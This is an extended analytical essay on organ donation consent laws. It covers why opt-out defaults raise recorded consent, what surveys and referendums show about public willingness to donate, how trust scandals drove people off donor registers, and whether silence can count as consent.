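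The best sign that people postpone registering as organ donors is that more than a quarter of unregistered people in the Massachusetts study joined the registry as soon as someone asked them. Boadu and colleagues found something similar in England, where they used a statistical model to group 2,180 survey respondents by attitude. The largest group, 46% of respondents, were those they called "uncommitted donors". These people generally supported donation, said they would consider it and knew that the register existed, but most had neither registered a decision nor discussed it with their families.

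The estimate of that group's size is not very reliable. Boadu and colleagues chose this survey from a series of twelve because it produced the most varied groups, and some of the others supported only two groups. Saying you "would consider it" is also a much weaker commitment than saying you would do it if the form were shorter.

Some people stay with the default because they keep putting off either the form or the decision itself. Under opt-in, those who have decided to donate but haven't filled out the form are not registered, even though they want to be donors. A shorter form won't help those who haven't decided, because they have nothing to record yet.

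### Not wanting to think about death

To decide about organ donation, people have to imagine their own death and surgeons opening their body. Johnson and Goldstein suggest that many people would rather avoid this, and they count sparing people the choice as a benefit of defaults. If this explanation is right, someone may stay with the default because they dislike the question, whatever they think of donation.

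The explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Respondents to the English surveys said whether not wanting to think about death put them off donating. Boadu and colleagues then combined these answers with those about trust, religion, family and wanting the body to stay whole into a single motivation score, so their model doesn't separately measure how much the thought of death mattered.

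They also interviewed 30 people, most of them Muslim and most either undecided or opted out. Many dreaded talking to their families about donation. One woman told her son that she wanted to donate, and he angrily promised to fight it. She dropped the subject, partly because he was expecting a child. Another had been happy to register until she received a message telling her to inform her family, which in her community meant making the decision jointly with her husband. Even people who strongly favoured donation often put off registering or talking to relatives about it. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is in England as a whole, but they show that some people stay silent to keep the peace at home.

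If people left the box on a form blank mainly to avoid the subject of organ donation, requiring an answer should increase registrations, but it did not in Massachusetts. This is some evidence against that explanation, although people can also avoid the subject by quickly clicking "no".

### Losses and the starting point

People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. A default sets the starting point from which people judge what counts as a loss.

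Johnson and Goldstein applied loss aversion to organ donation after their research participants said that being a donor would give them satisfaction, but that they disliked the thought of their body no longer being intact. A non-donor who signs up gains the satisfaction but loses the comfort of expecting to stay whole, and a donor who withdraws makes the reverse trade. In both cases, what the person would give up weighs more than what they would gain.

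A little algebra shows who would be affected. Let *g* be the satisfaction of being a donor, *b* the discomfort about the body, and *λ* the extra weight that people give to losses, where *λ* is greater than 1. A non-donor signs up only if

*g* > *λb*

and a donor withdraws only if

*b* > *λg*

Anyone for whom *g*/*b* lies between 1/*λ* and *λ* keeps whichever status the law assigns. If losses count twice as much as gains, this includes everyone whose satisfaction is between half and twice their discomfort. People with a stronger preference either way end up with the same status under both laws.

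Loss aversion would also explain why the yes/no question in Massachusetts did no better than the opt-in box. The question removed the pre-filled answer, but unregistered people still started as non-donors deciding whether to give something up. However, those people may not have wanted to donate, which would explain the result just as easily.

The evidence for loss aversion in donation is indirect, since it rests on what participants happened to mention. *Enhanced “Green Nudging”* describes a more direct measurement from a study of green electricity by Pichert and Katsikopoulos. People asked for more money to give up green electricity when it was their default than they were willing to pay to get it. That test would be hard to run on organ donation, because paying donors is generally illegal and many people would find the question offensive.

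If loss aversion keeps people at the default, a person who stays silent sincerely prefers their current status and isn't hiding a different wish. The same person would prefer to remain a donor in Austria and a non-donor in Germany. Their silence shows only that their feelings about donation are too weak to make them switch.

### The default as advice

People may also stay with a default because they take it as a recommendation. If the law makes everyone a donor unless they opt out, people may infer that lawmakers think donating is the right thing to do.

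In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested whether people treat a default as a recommendation. For this to happen, policymakers' attitudes must influence which default they choose, and other people must be able to infer those attitudes from the default. The paper reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving with American university students. When participants played the policymaker, those who were more willing to be donors were more likely to choose an opt-out rule. When participants were told which default a policymaker had chosen, most took it as a sign of what the policymaker thought people should do.

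Both results seem solid, since a preregistered replication of the first three experiments, with 602 Americans recruited online, reproduced them. McKenzie and colleagues also found evidence that people stay with a default because they see it as advice, but only in a retirement-saving scenario. For organ donation, they showed that people notice the advice, but not that they follow it.

People have better reasons to take advice about pensions, because an employer may well know more than a new recruit. Johnson and Goldstein describe a firm that raised its default contribution from nothing to 3% of salary. The share of new employees who saved anything rose from 31% to 86%, but fewer chose to save more than 3%, even though employers often match contributions of up to 6%. Some employees may have taken 3% as the recommended amount. Others may have worried less about retirement once they were saving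 something, which made them less inclined to fill in a form.

Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this in their meta-analysis of 58 default effects. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, their summary in Behavioral Scientist, describes the three routes they considered: endorsement, where the default looks like advice; ease, where keeping the default takes less effort; and endowment, where people treat the default as something they already have. Effects were larger in studies where the default worked through endorsement or endowment, but not in those where it worked through ease. Effort may still matter, since switching is easy in most experiments and there is little variation in effort to study. The studies also differed in many other ways.

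An opt-out law may also influence what people think others expect of them. In one of the German experiments in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, participants who imagined an opt-out system felt more obliged to be a donor after death than those who imagined an opt-in system, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But the opt-out group had read that 99% of people were registered, while the opt-in group had read that 40% were, so participants may have been responding to the number of other donors rather than to the law.

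When people follow a default as advice, their silence shows that they trust whoever set it. That could be reasonable, as when a patient accepts a surgeon's suggestion without having a view on the alternatives. But the opinion they are following is the government's, so their silence is not independent support for donation. A person who distrusts the government could take the same advice as a reason to object.

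### A change in what donating means

The default might also change what people think they are agreeing to. *The Meaning of Default Options for Potential Organ Donors* (Davidai, Gilovich and Ross, 2012) proposes that becoming a donor seems like a notable sacrifice where people must sign up, and like ordinary good citizenship where everyone is a donor unless they object.

Three studies tested whether the default changes how people see organ donation by asking them to compare it with other acts. In the first, Americans considered someone's decision in either an opt-in or an opt-out country. They saw agreeing to donate as a more significant act under opt-in, and declining as a worse failure of responsibility under opt-out. The second study found the same difference between residents of Germany, which has an opt-in system, and residents of Austria, which has an opt-out system.

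Under opt-in, people thought donating was more like leaving half their estate to charity than leaving 5% of it, and more like working on a political campaign than voting for a mayor. Under opt-out, they thought refusing to donate was more like missing their child's graduation than missing a baseball game.

In the third study, Americans rated acts that demanded different amounts of effort and self-sacrifice, and the researchers used the ratings to place the acts on a scale. Organ donation in an opt-in country was close to giving half of one's wealth to charity at death, while donation in an opt-out country fell between letting someone go ahead in a queue and volunteering some time to help the poor.

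These differences are large, given that the operation is the same in both countries. But the participants may have been describing the two situations accurately. A German donor has thought about donation and signed something, while an Austrian donor may have done nothing. Signing up is a bigger act than not objecting, and a person could say so without thinking that donation itself means something different in Austria. The studies measured how people describe donation, not whether they would register, so the link between the two is an inference.

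A newer result gives mixed support to the idea that donation seems more ordinary under opt-out. If it does, donors should expect less credit for it. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Austrians, who live under opt-out, expected less social approval for donating than Germans did, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference disappeared in the randomised experiment, where participants only imagined living under one system or the other. Perhaps a country's rule changes the meaning of donation only after people have lived with it for years. Or Germans and Austrians may expect different amounts of credit for reasons unrelated to the rule.

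If the default does change the meaning of donating, a German who doesn't register as a donor is passing up an act of unusual generosity, which hardly anyone would count as opposition to donation. An Austrian who doesn't opt out is declining to do something that looks antisocial. We can't infer from either person's choice what they think about the question the other faced.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

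People who say that defaults "distort" choices usually assume that a preference already exists. On this view, someone may have decided to be a donor but not registered because of inertia. He could state his decision if asked, and his answer would stay the same from day to day and however the question was worded.

Johnson and Goldstein think many people have not decided whether they want to donate their organs. Such a person may want to help strangers, feel squeamish and have a mother who would be upset, but has never weighed these considerations together. When asked, the person works out an answer on the spot, and the form of the question influences which considerations come to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

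Researchers asked patients, graduate students and physicians to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Half of each group saw the treatments' results as survival rates, and half saw the same results as death rates. The wording changed the choices of all three groups, including the physicians, who could easily have converted one figure into the other.

Surveys in England suggest that many people have not decided whether to donate their organs. According to Boadu and colleagues, about 80% supported organ donation in principle, but only 56% said they were willing to donate some or all of their own organs. Another 25% said they would consider it. About 37% said they had registered a decision to donate. Some of the drop from 56% to 37% may come from people who know what they want but have put off registering. But the 25% who would only consider donating don't seem to have decided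 yet. Steffel and colleagues note that people without a strong preference tend to skip the decision, in which case an opt-out law registers them as donors.

The experiments conflict. If people's preferences were fixed, the default should make little difference when switching is easy, yet it made a large difference in the hypothetical experiment where switching took one click. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, in *Defaults versus framing*, reproduced that result with a much larger sample. But when they adapted the organ donation scenario to the design of another well-known default experiment, they found no default effect. Small changes in how researchers set up the question evidently matter, as one would expect if people work out their answers as they go. This also means that the default effect is less dependable than its fame suggests.

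The Massachusetts study, which used real registrations, points the other way, since its participants behaved as if they had settled preferences. But it can't show when they formed those preferences, and someone might have constructed one in five seconds at the motor vehicle office and then kept it for twenty years.

People probably stay with the default for different reasons. Some may already have a wish about donation that staying with the default doesn't reveal, but many may not have one until someone asks.

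### Telling the explanations apart

*Framing the Default* (2024) lists effort, implied advice and a preference for the status quo as competing explanations of default effects. They compete as accounts of the main cause, but one person can have all three motives. To separate them, a researcher has to change one thing that matters under only one explanation. The table shows what that would involve.

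| Explanation | Can it operate when switching takes one click? | What should weaken the default effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the rule | No, if participants have read it | Telling people the rule |
| Paperwork | Hardly | Making it easier to switch |
| Avoiding thoughts of death | Partly | Requiring an answer |
| Loss aversion | Yes | Asking people who have no status yet |
| Implied advice | Yes | Choosing the default by lottery and saying so |
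| Changed meaning | Yes | Describing donation in the same terms under both rules |

Default effects can appear even when people know the rule and can switch without paperwork, but ignorance and paperwork may both matter a great deal outside the laboratory. In France and Greece, most people surveyed didn't know the rule, so ignorance alone could explain much of why nearly everyone there is recorded as consenting.

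The explanations in the last three rows are much harder to separate, because an ordinary default sets a starting point, looks like advice and may change what donating means, all at once. McKenzie and colleagues measured the advice people infer from a default, and Davidai and colleagues measured the meaning people attach to donation. Neither team observed real donation decisions.

The lottery in the table would be a cheap way to test whether implied advice explains the default effect. Participants who know that a coin toss picked their starting status have no reason to treat it as advice, but they still have something to lose. Any default effect that remained could not come from implied advice. Researchers could in principle use a working donor registry, such as the one in Massachusetts, to test this with real registrations, although American law would prevent them from starting anyone off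 as a donor.

In experiments by White and colleagues, defaults had less effect when people took longer to decide. If the same is true of organ donation, it would fit better with people choosing the first acceptable answer than with people carefully weighing a recommendation and accepting it. But people who already know what they want may also decide faster, so researchers would need to control how long participants spend on the question before drawing strong conclusions.

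## Do people in opt-out countries approve of donation more?

On the 2003 chart, 99.98% of Austrians counted as consenting to donation. A few years later, interviewers for the European Commission asked more than 26,000 people across the EU whether they would donate an organ after their death. HealthManagement's *Organs* (2010) reports that 55% said yes, 27% said no and 18% had no view, and that 41% of respondents in Austria said no.

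Surveys can find opposition that a register misses, but some measure approval of organ donation in general, others of being a donor personally, and others of a law that presumes consent. People often approve of one of these without approving of the others.

### What Americans approve of

The *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025) is the newest large survey to cover support for donation, donor registration and presumed consent. HRSA, the US federal agency that oversees transplantation, collected answers from 10,008 adults between September 2024 and February 2025. The survey found that 92.7% supported organ donation, 53.8% had signed up as donors, and 53.3% would support presumed consent in the United States.

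Among those who had not signed up or weren't sure, 46.8% said they would definitely or probably want their organs donated. Adding them to the registered donors gives about 75% who want to donate, well below the 93% who support donation. Of the unregistered people who wanted to donate, only about two-thirds were willing to sign up.

The 93% partly reflects the answer options. HRSA asked people whether they strongly supported, supported, opposed or strongly opposed donation, with no neutral option, so some of the 93% may simply have had nothing against it. In the American Society of Transplant Surgeons' *General population survey results*, three-quarters of people said they felt positive or very positive about donation.

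Germany has a similar gap between attitudes and recorded decisions. A 2019 survey by its federal health education agency found that 84% of respondents had a positive attitude to organ donation, while 36% had a donor card. The card can also record a refusal, so the share who had agreed in writing was probably lower.

HRSA also asked people what they would do if the United States treated everyone as a donor unless they opted out. The table breaks the answers down by people's existing position.

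| Group | Supports presumed consent | Would opt out |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 53.3% | 37.2% |
| Signed up as donors | 62.1% | 23.7% |
| Not signed up | 42.4% | 54.9% |
| Do not support organ donation | 26.2% | 56.7% |

Nearly a quarter of registered donors said they would opt out. Some may object to the state presuming their consent. Others probably misunderstood the question, since opting out would reverse their decision to donate.

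Of the people who did not support organ donation, 43% did not say they would opt out, even though they had just read the opt-out rule and could say so in the survey without any paperwork. Under a real opt-out law, those who did not opt out would count as consenting to something they don't support.

A group can also support the law more and yet be less willing to donate under it. Americans aged 18 to 34 were more likely than those over 65 to support presumed consent (58.8% versus 47.4%), but also more likely to say they would opt out (41.1% versus 33.8%).

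If Americans acted on their answers to HRSA's survey, about 63% would remain donors under an opt-out law. Every opt-out country on the 2003 chart had a rate of at least 85.9%, and in England only 4% of residents have opted out. Americans may be more hostile to the idea than Europeans, but many of those who say they would opt out would probably never take the time to do it.

These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Only about 3% of the people HRSA tried to reach by telephone took part, and four-fifths of the sample came from the web instead. HRSA weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education and region, but weighting can't correct for a greater interest in organ donation among people who agree to a survey about it.

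### Comparing countries

The European Commission's Special Eurobarometer survey, published in June 2010, is better suited to comparing the two kinds of law. It found no clear difference in willingness between opt-in and opt-out countries. The table lists some of its results beside the effective consent rates from the 2003 chart. The Dutch figure comes from a separate 2010 survey, Statistics Netherlands' *More than half of adults prepared to donate their organs*, and the British figure comes from British Religion in Numbers, a research site that reported the Eurobarometer's UK results.

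| Country | Law at the time | Said they would donate | Effective consent rate, 2003 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Opt-out | 83% | 85.9% |
| Belgium | Opt-out | 72% | 98% |
| Austria | Opt-out | At most 59% | 99.98% |
| United Kingdom | Opt-in | 61% | 17.17% |
| Netherlands | Opt-in | 54% | 27.5% |

Britons were at least as willing to donate as Austrians, although Austria's effective consent rate was almost six times Britain's. Among the three opt-out countries, the one whose people were most willing to donate had the lowest effective consent rate. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, but these comparisons show that consent rates can be a very poor guide to which country's people are more willing to donate.

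Other surveys found wide differences among countries that presume consent. Radio Prague's *Most Czechs not willing to donate organs for transplant* reports an earlier Eurobarometer in which 44% of Czechs were willing, compared with an EU average of 56%. In a 2018 Ipsos survey, summarised in Statista's *Attitudes towards organ donation in Europe by country*, 72% of Spaniards and 30% of Russians said they would allow surgeons to remove their organs.

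By contrast, Mossialos and colleagues (2008) had found in survey data from the early 2000s that people in countries with presumed consent were more willing to donate. Their data covered the 15 countries then in the EU, whereas the 2009 survey covered 27. Several of the newer members, including the Czech Republic, had opt-out laws and low willingness to donate, so the added countries may explain part of the disagreement.

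Distrust is one reason willingness to donate varies so much. HealthManagement reports that almost a third of the Europeans who were unwilling gave no reason. Of the rest, a quarter feared manipulation of the body and a fifth distrusted the system. Distrust was most common in Greece (45%), the Czech Republic (33%), Slovakia (31%) and Italy (30%).

In the American survey, 62% of people who supported donation trusted the health care system most or almost all of the time, compared with 38% of those who did not. Trust still predicted support after HRSA adjusted for other attitudes and demographics, but the strongest predictors were having a family that supported donation, believing that a body should be buried whole, and thinking that donation was against one's religion.

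### Approval of the law

People in opt-out countries seem more content with their consent law. In the student survey described in *Governance quality indicators for organ procurement policies*, support for the national rule was higher in opt-out countries than in Denmark and Germany, which had opt-in. Most of the Danish and German students knew their country's rule and would have preferred opt-out. The survey report calls this "informed opposition". It calls the position in Greece and Spain "uninformed support" because many students there favoured opt-out without knowing their country already had it.

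If most Danish and German students also preferred opt-out, they may not have disagreed much with students in opt-out countries. The students in opt-out countries would then have been more satisfied because their law already matched what most students in both groups wanted.

A student sample probably overstates public support for presumed consent, since support in the American survey was highest among younger people and those with more education. *Attitudes of European students towards family decision-making* suggests that an opt-out system could attract significant support if families could decide on the dead person's behalf. HRSA's question likewise described a system in which strong objections from the family would prevent donation. Neither result shows much support for a law that gives families no say.

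People in opt-in countries can also hold firm moral views about donation. In a Danish survey, *From motivation to acceptability*, 68.6% agreed that anyone willing to receive an organ has a duty to be a donor, and 96.6% saw donation as something you do to help others. Only 5.6% saw it as an unpleasant sacrifice, which fits poorly with the theory that people see donation as a major sacrifice where they must sign up. Denmark's low registration rate barely reflected these views.

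### Do attitudes change after the law does?

A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once, can't show whether a law changes attitudes. If willingness were higher in opt-out countries, the law might have made donation seem normal, or parliaments might have passed the law because voters already supported donation.

As with donor rates, testing whether an opt-out law changes attitudes requires figures from before and after the law, and from a similar country that kept its old rule, because attitudes can shift without any new law. American support for presumed consent, for example, rose from 41.9% in 2005 to 56.3% in 2019, and was 53.3% in 2025. The share who said they would opt out also rose, from 29.7% in 2005 to 37.2% in 2025. Part of both changes may come from the survey method, since HRSA used only telephone interviews until 2012 and mostly online forms after that.

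In all five American surveys since 1993, between 90% and 95% of people have supported donation in general, so a new law could raise support only slightly. Willingness to be a donor has more room to change.

The limited evidence from countries that switched to opt-out gives no sign of a large rise in willingness to donate. In 2009, 61% of people in the United Kingdom said they would donate. In the English surveys from 2018 to 2022, which span the change in the law, 56% said so. People in those surveys could also answer that they would consider donating, so the lower figure doesn't show that willingness fell.

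In the Netherlands, about 10% of adults rejected donation in the 2010 survey, when the country still had an opt-in system. By January 2026, 31% had registered a "no". More people may have come to oppose donation, but roughly a third of adults in the 2010 survey had neither agreed to donate nor rejected it. Once the government asked everyone for a decision and counted silence as permission, many in that group may have refused.

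A law also seems unlikely to directly change the attitudes of people who don't know about it, such as most of those surveyed in France. It could still affect attitudes indirectly, for instance by making transplants more common, but that would take years to show up in a survey.

### When people could vote or object

In a Swiss referendum on 15 May 2022, 60.2% of those who voted approved a change to opt-out that lets relatives refuse if they believe the dead person would have objected. This is unusually good evidence of support for a consent law, because the result was binding and both sides had campaigned.

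The Swiss vote is weaker evidence about how many people there want to be donors. A willing donor could vote no because she thinks the state should ask first, and someone who intended to opt out could vote yes. The American figures suggest that neither position is rare. Turnout was also only about 40%, so roughly 24% of eligible voters voted yes and 16% voted no. It would be wrong to count the abstainers as supporters, but an opt-out register does something similar when it treats people who don't reply as consenting.

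In Brazil, by contrast, presumed consent lasted less than a year. A 1997 law, in force from January 1998, presumed that adults were donors unless their identity card or driving licence recorded an objection. Many people had an objection added, and it was widely feared that surgeons would take organs from patients who were still alive. Doctors' organisations opposed the law, and in practice doctors kept asking families. The government withdrew presumed consent in October 1998. Relatives still decide today, and *Trends in organ- and tissue-specific donation refusals in São Paulo, Brazil* describes the donation terms they sign.

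Before 1998, Brazilians who had recorded no choice were not donors, so they had no reason to object. Those who rushed to object under the new law had clearly not meant their earlier silence as approval. They may still have been willing to donate under a system they trusted, since even someone who admires donation might refuse for fear of what a hospital could do to them while they were still alive.

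Chile introduced presumed consent in 2010 and let people register an objection when they renewed their identity cards. Many did, and donor rates fell. In 2013 Chile made objecting harder by requiring a notarised declaration, and gave people who had not objected priority for transplants.

The Chilean objectors had to visit the civil registry anyway, so saying no took little extra effort. If the notary rule had applied from the start, many of them would presumably have stayed silent and been counted as willing. A low objection rate under such a rule would reflect the trouble of visiting a notary as much as public opinion.

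### When trust falls

In 2021, staff in Kentucky were preparing to recover organs from a man whom doctors had mistakenly declared dead. He survived, and the case became widely known in 2024. AP's *People opt out of organ donation programs* describes the reaction in countries with different defaults. In the week after the coverage, an average of 170 Americans a day left the national donor register, ten times as many as in the same week of 2023. In France, which presumes consent, the number of people registering a refusal rose from about 100 a day to 1,000.

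The new French objectors had counted as consenting donors until that week. Some may have been content to donate before the news broke. Others may have learned from the same reports that the law presumed their consent or that a refusal register existed, so the jump could reflect lost trust, earlier ignorance, or both. It was also small relative to the population. At 1,000 objections a day, about one French resident in 10,000 would have objected in a week.

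A larger wave of removals followed in the United States in 2025. In July, HHS (2025), the federal health department, announced that it had found systemic failings in organ recovery. It had investigated one procurement organisation and reported that at least 28 patients may not have been dead when staff began preparing to remove their organs, and that 73 showed neurological signs incompatible with donation. The day before, the New York Times had published its own reports of rushed or premature attempts to recover organs.

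The Newsweek report reposted in *Mass exodus from organ donor registries* (2025) says that removals from the national register then averaged 412 a day, up from 52 a day a week earlier. Many outlets quoted this as a "700% increase", but it excludes removals from state registers. Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists* (2026) reports more than 5,400 removals from California's register in the weeks after 20 July and over 6,000 from Texas's during the month.

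*Withdrawals from deceased donor registries* (2025) quotes a letter in which AOPO, the trade association for procurement organisations, called the spike in removals the largest ever recorded. In January 2026, AOPO put the year's total in the tens of thousands and blamed misinformation and confusion. Its members' conduct was under investigation, so it had an interest in that explanation. The federal findings gave people some reason for concern, and in August 2026 HHS decertified Network for Hope, the Kentucky organisation at the centre of the scandal.

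The US has no reliable national total of removals from organ donor registers. KFF Health News' *Lost in Transmission* explains that states run most of the registers and have no shared requirement to report removals. Florida's records show more than 1.5 million removals in 2023 and over 1.2 million in 2025, numbers so large that they probably measure something different from the counts elsewhere. In Texas, more than 570,000 people joined the register in 2025 and over 31,000 asked to leave, so about 18 people joined for each one who asked to leave.

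About 170 million Americans are registered donors, according to GOOD, so even 100,000 removals would be fewer than one in every thousand. Most registered donors stayed registered through the scandal, but many may not have heard about it. Others may have meant to leave and not done so, since inertia can keep people in a choice they made as well as in a default they never responded to.

Unlike the Brazilian and French objectors, who had previously said nothing, the people who left had once said yes. Their removals show that real agreement can depend on trust in the people who carry it out. In HRSA's survey, completed before the 2025 reports, 16% of people who were willing to sign up but had not done so worried that doctors would not treat them if they were in serious medical need. But distrust doesn't always lead to refusal. *Attitudes toward posthumous organ donation in Kazakhstan* found fears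 of corruption and organ trafficking both among people who had consented and among those who had refused. One 22-year-old man feared that someone might steal and sell his organs, but was still willing to donate.

Deceased kidney donors in the United States fell from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Removals from donor registers can explain almost none of this drop of 663, because only about 11 in every 100,000 Americans die each year in a way that allows donation, according to estimates that Kessler and Roth cite. Axios also reports that the number of kidneys recovered began to fall in June, before the July reports but in the same month that a Senate investigation raised safety concerns. If distrust reduced donation, it was probably mainly because families refused at the hospital or staff became more cautious.

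Leaving a register can be harder than joining one. Raven Kinser had registered as a donor in Michigan, then moved to Virginia and applied for a licence there in 2024. The Virginia form had a box for joining the register but none for leaving it, and she left the box blank. She died six months later, and KFF Health News reports that, according to her parents, the procurement organisation relied on her Michigan registration. Her parents believe she had changed her mind. Virginia's register records only people who say yes, so it had no record of a refusal. On 20 November 2026, California began letting people leave its register during a motor vehicle transaction, according to Donate Life California's *California DMV Enhances Donor Registry Removal Process* (2026).

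## Is failing to object a form of consent?

Relatives often don't accept that silence amounts to consent, and neither do many philosophers. Defenders of opt-out laws disagree about why silence should be enough. Some argue that it can be a genuine act of consent. Others use it to guess what the person wanted, and still others hold that surgeons don't need consent from someone who ought to have given it. Because these arguments depend on different facts, one could justify a country's law even if the others fail.

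### When silence is an answer

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives an example of real consent by silence. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman says that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. According to Simmons, the members have consented to the change and now have an obligation to come on Tuesday. Philosophers call this tacit consent. It binds people as much as saying "aye" would, but only under five conditions:

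1. The person knows that the situation calls for their consent.
2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for the person.

The first three conditions exclude people who stay silent because they have misunderstood something. The other two exclude people who can't object or don't dare to, as when a chairman tells objectors to cut off an arm. Ordinary nervousness about contradicting the chairman isn't enough to exclude someone.

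Simmons used these conditions against John Locke's claim that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory or using its roads. Hardly anyone has been asked anything like the chairman's question about their government, so Simmons concluded that hardly anyone has consented to it. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, is more optimistic about organ donation. He argues that, under suitable background conditions, failing to register an objection is itself consent, so the law doesn't need to presume consent.

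The table applies Simmons's conditions to the two countries that switched in 2020.

| Condition | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Knows consent is in question | Often not: many people missed the change in the law | Yes, for those who read and understood the letter |
| Has an invitation to object | Only through general publicity | Yes: a letter asks every adult for an answer |
| Knows when time runs out | Only that it ends at death | Only that it ends at death |
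| Can object easily | Yes, for people who use the internet | Yes, for most people |
| Suffers no serious penalty | Yes | Yes |

England does worst on the second condition. The driving licence form lets people say yes to donation but not no. It is as if the chairman had asked those in favour to say "aye" and then counted the silent as in favour too. In *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, Saunders (2023) accepts that England's switch may have been problematic if the pandemic kept people from hearing about it.

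The Dutch letter is much closer to the chairman's question. Neither country can tell people when their time to object will end, but Simmons allows the period to be fairly loose. Some other countries do worse on the last two conditions. Chile makes objecting hard by requiring a notarised declaration, and Singapore gives people who opt out lower priority for a transplant, which could be a serious threat to someone whose kidneys are failing.

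Some Dutch adults presumably threw the letter away unread. Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, suggests that they may have consented anyway. He imagines a board member who daydreams while the chairman announces a Tuesday meeting. Her colleagues could reasonably tell her that she has to come because she didn't object. Simmons would deny that she consented, because she didn't know what was happening. Edward thinks she may have, because missing the announcement was her own fault. If so, a Dutch adult who ignored a clear official letter may have consented, but someone in England who never heard of the law has not.

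But Edward also allows that some obligations, such as a duty to obey a government, may be too serious to arise from inattention. The same could be true of permission to remove someone's organs. Board members chose to join a board where silence has a known meaning, whereas a donation law applies to people who never chose to be covered by it.

Critics object that silence is unreliable evidence because, unlike someone who returns a form, someone who doesn't may never have known there was anything to answer. Some of these critics prefer active choice, and Saunders's 2023 paper is mainly a reply to them. He points out that a government can fairly penalise people for not answering only if it has told them what they have to do. Even then, some people will tick "yes" as thoughtlessly as they accept cookies on a website. Saunders argues that if a government can inform people well enough to make active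 choice fair, it can inform them just as well under an opt-out law.

That is a good reply to someone who wants to replace opt-out with active choice, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Some people will miss even a well-designed letter. Opt-out makes them donors, whereas active choice would leave them with no recorded answer, so officials would know they still had to ask.

### Guessing what the person wanted

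Simmons distinguishes consenting from doing something that suggests one would consent if asked. Presumed consent, taken literally, is a claim about what people would have said. The philosopher Carl Cohen defended it in 1992, arguing that because most people are willing to donate, the law should presume willingness rather than refusal.

Two American polls support the claim that most people want to donate their organs. *Does How We Ask for Organs Determine Whether People Decide to Donate?* (Carroll, 2005) reports that 69% of respondents to a 1993 Gallup poll were very or somewhat likely to want their organs donated, as were 67% in a 1999 Pew survey. More than a quarter said they would probably not want this.

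Robert Veatch and Jonathan Pitt used similar figures against Cohen's position in 1995. They argued that if about 30% of people are unwilling to donate, a law that presumes consent will be wrong about many people. They also objected to the name "presumed consent" because, in their view, it hides the fact that these laws let the state take organs without consent.

Saunders supports opt-out but agrees with them about the name. He argues that consent is something a person does, so a favourable attitude doesn't count as consent. In an example from his 2023 paper, 99% of people in an opt-in country have signed the register, and a surgeon removes a patient's organs without checking whether this patient is on it. The surgeon's guess is very likely to be right, but he has still acted irresponsibly.

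A defender of presumed consent could reply that the surgeon was wrong because he could have looked up the answer, whereas we can only guess what someone wanted if they died without leaving an answer. That seems right, but it changes the argument. The defender now claims only that the law has to rely on a guess and should use the one that is wrong least often, not that the silent person consented.

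### Comparing the two mistakes

In *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, Gill (2004) accepts that under an opt-out law, doctors will take organs from some people who didn't want to donate. But under an opt-in law, some people who wanted to donate are buried with their organs. Gill argues that the two mistakes are equally bad and that an opt-out law leads to fewer of them.

Suppose 100 people died without recording a decision, and 70 of them were willing to donate while 30 were not. If the legal default alone determines the outcome, opt-in goes against the wishes of 70 people and opt-out against those of 30. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, opt-out is clearly better.

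Now suppose that an unwanted removal is *w* times as bad as a missed donation. Opt-out does less harm only if

30*w* < 70

so *w* has to be below about 2.3. Someone who thinks an unwanted removal is three times as bad should prefer opt-in, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes. The limit depends heavily on how many silent people are willing.

| Willing, out of 100 silent people | Mistakes under opt-in | Mistakes under opt-out | Opt-out does less harm if *w* is below |
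|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 9 |

Many people think it is a worse mistake to take organs from someone who didn't want to donate than to fail to take them from someone who did. Similarly, most of us would consider it worse to take furniture a dead neighbour had wanted to keep in the family than to leave behind furniture she had wanted us to have. On this view, people have a right to have their bodies left alone, but no equally strong right to have their generous plans carried out.

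Saunders, citing Gill, replies that nobody can simply leave a dead body alone. Someone has to bury it, cremate it or do something else with it, so the choice is between ways of handling the body, and the person's wishes should guide all of them. This weakens the comparison with furniture. But people generally expect a funeral and not an operation before it, so it is still reasonable to give unwanted removals some extra weight. Gill's argument can still hold if this weight, *w*, is 2 but not if it is 10, and nobody has a method for measuring it.

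The figure of 70 is also doubtful, because the Gallup and Pew polls included people who had already signed up. Of every 100 unregistered Americans in HRSA's survey, only about 47 wanted to donate, and opt-in would frustrate their wishes. Opt-out would frustrate up to 53, if everyone else counts as unwilling. Even with *w* at 1, opt-out would make fewer mistakes than opt-in only if at least seven of those 53 registered an objection. That many might well do so, but the advantage would be much smaller than 70 against 30.

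The count changes again if relatives decide whenever there is no recorded answer. If they agree half the time regardless of what the person wanted, 35 of the 70 willing people don't donate and 15 of the 30 unwilling people do, which makes 50 mistakes under either default. Real families do better than chance because they often know something about the person, but the example shows that Gill's comparison applies mainly to laws that give families little say.

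### If it would be wrong to refuse

Saunders's earlier and bolder argument, in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation* (2010), doesn't require silence to be consent or even evidence of willingness. He borrowed the idea of "normative consent" from the political philosopher David Estlund. In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed, and an experienced flight attendant tells the uninjured passengers that they can save the others if they follow her instructions. One passenger refuses. Estlund argues that the refusal is wrong and therefore has no force, so the passenger has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed.

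Saunders argues that most people have a duty to agree to donate their organs after death, because donating burdens most people little or not at all and can save lives. If someone has a duty to agree, he argues, it doesn't matter that they never did.

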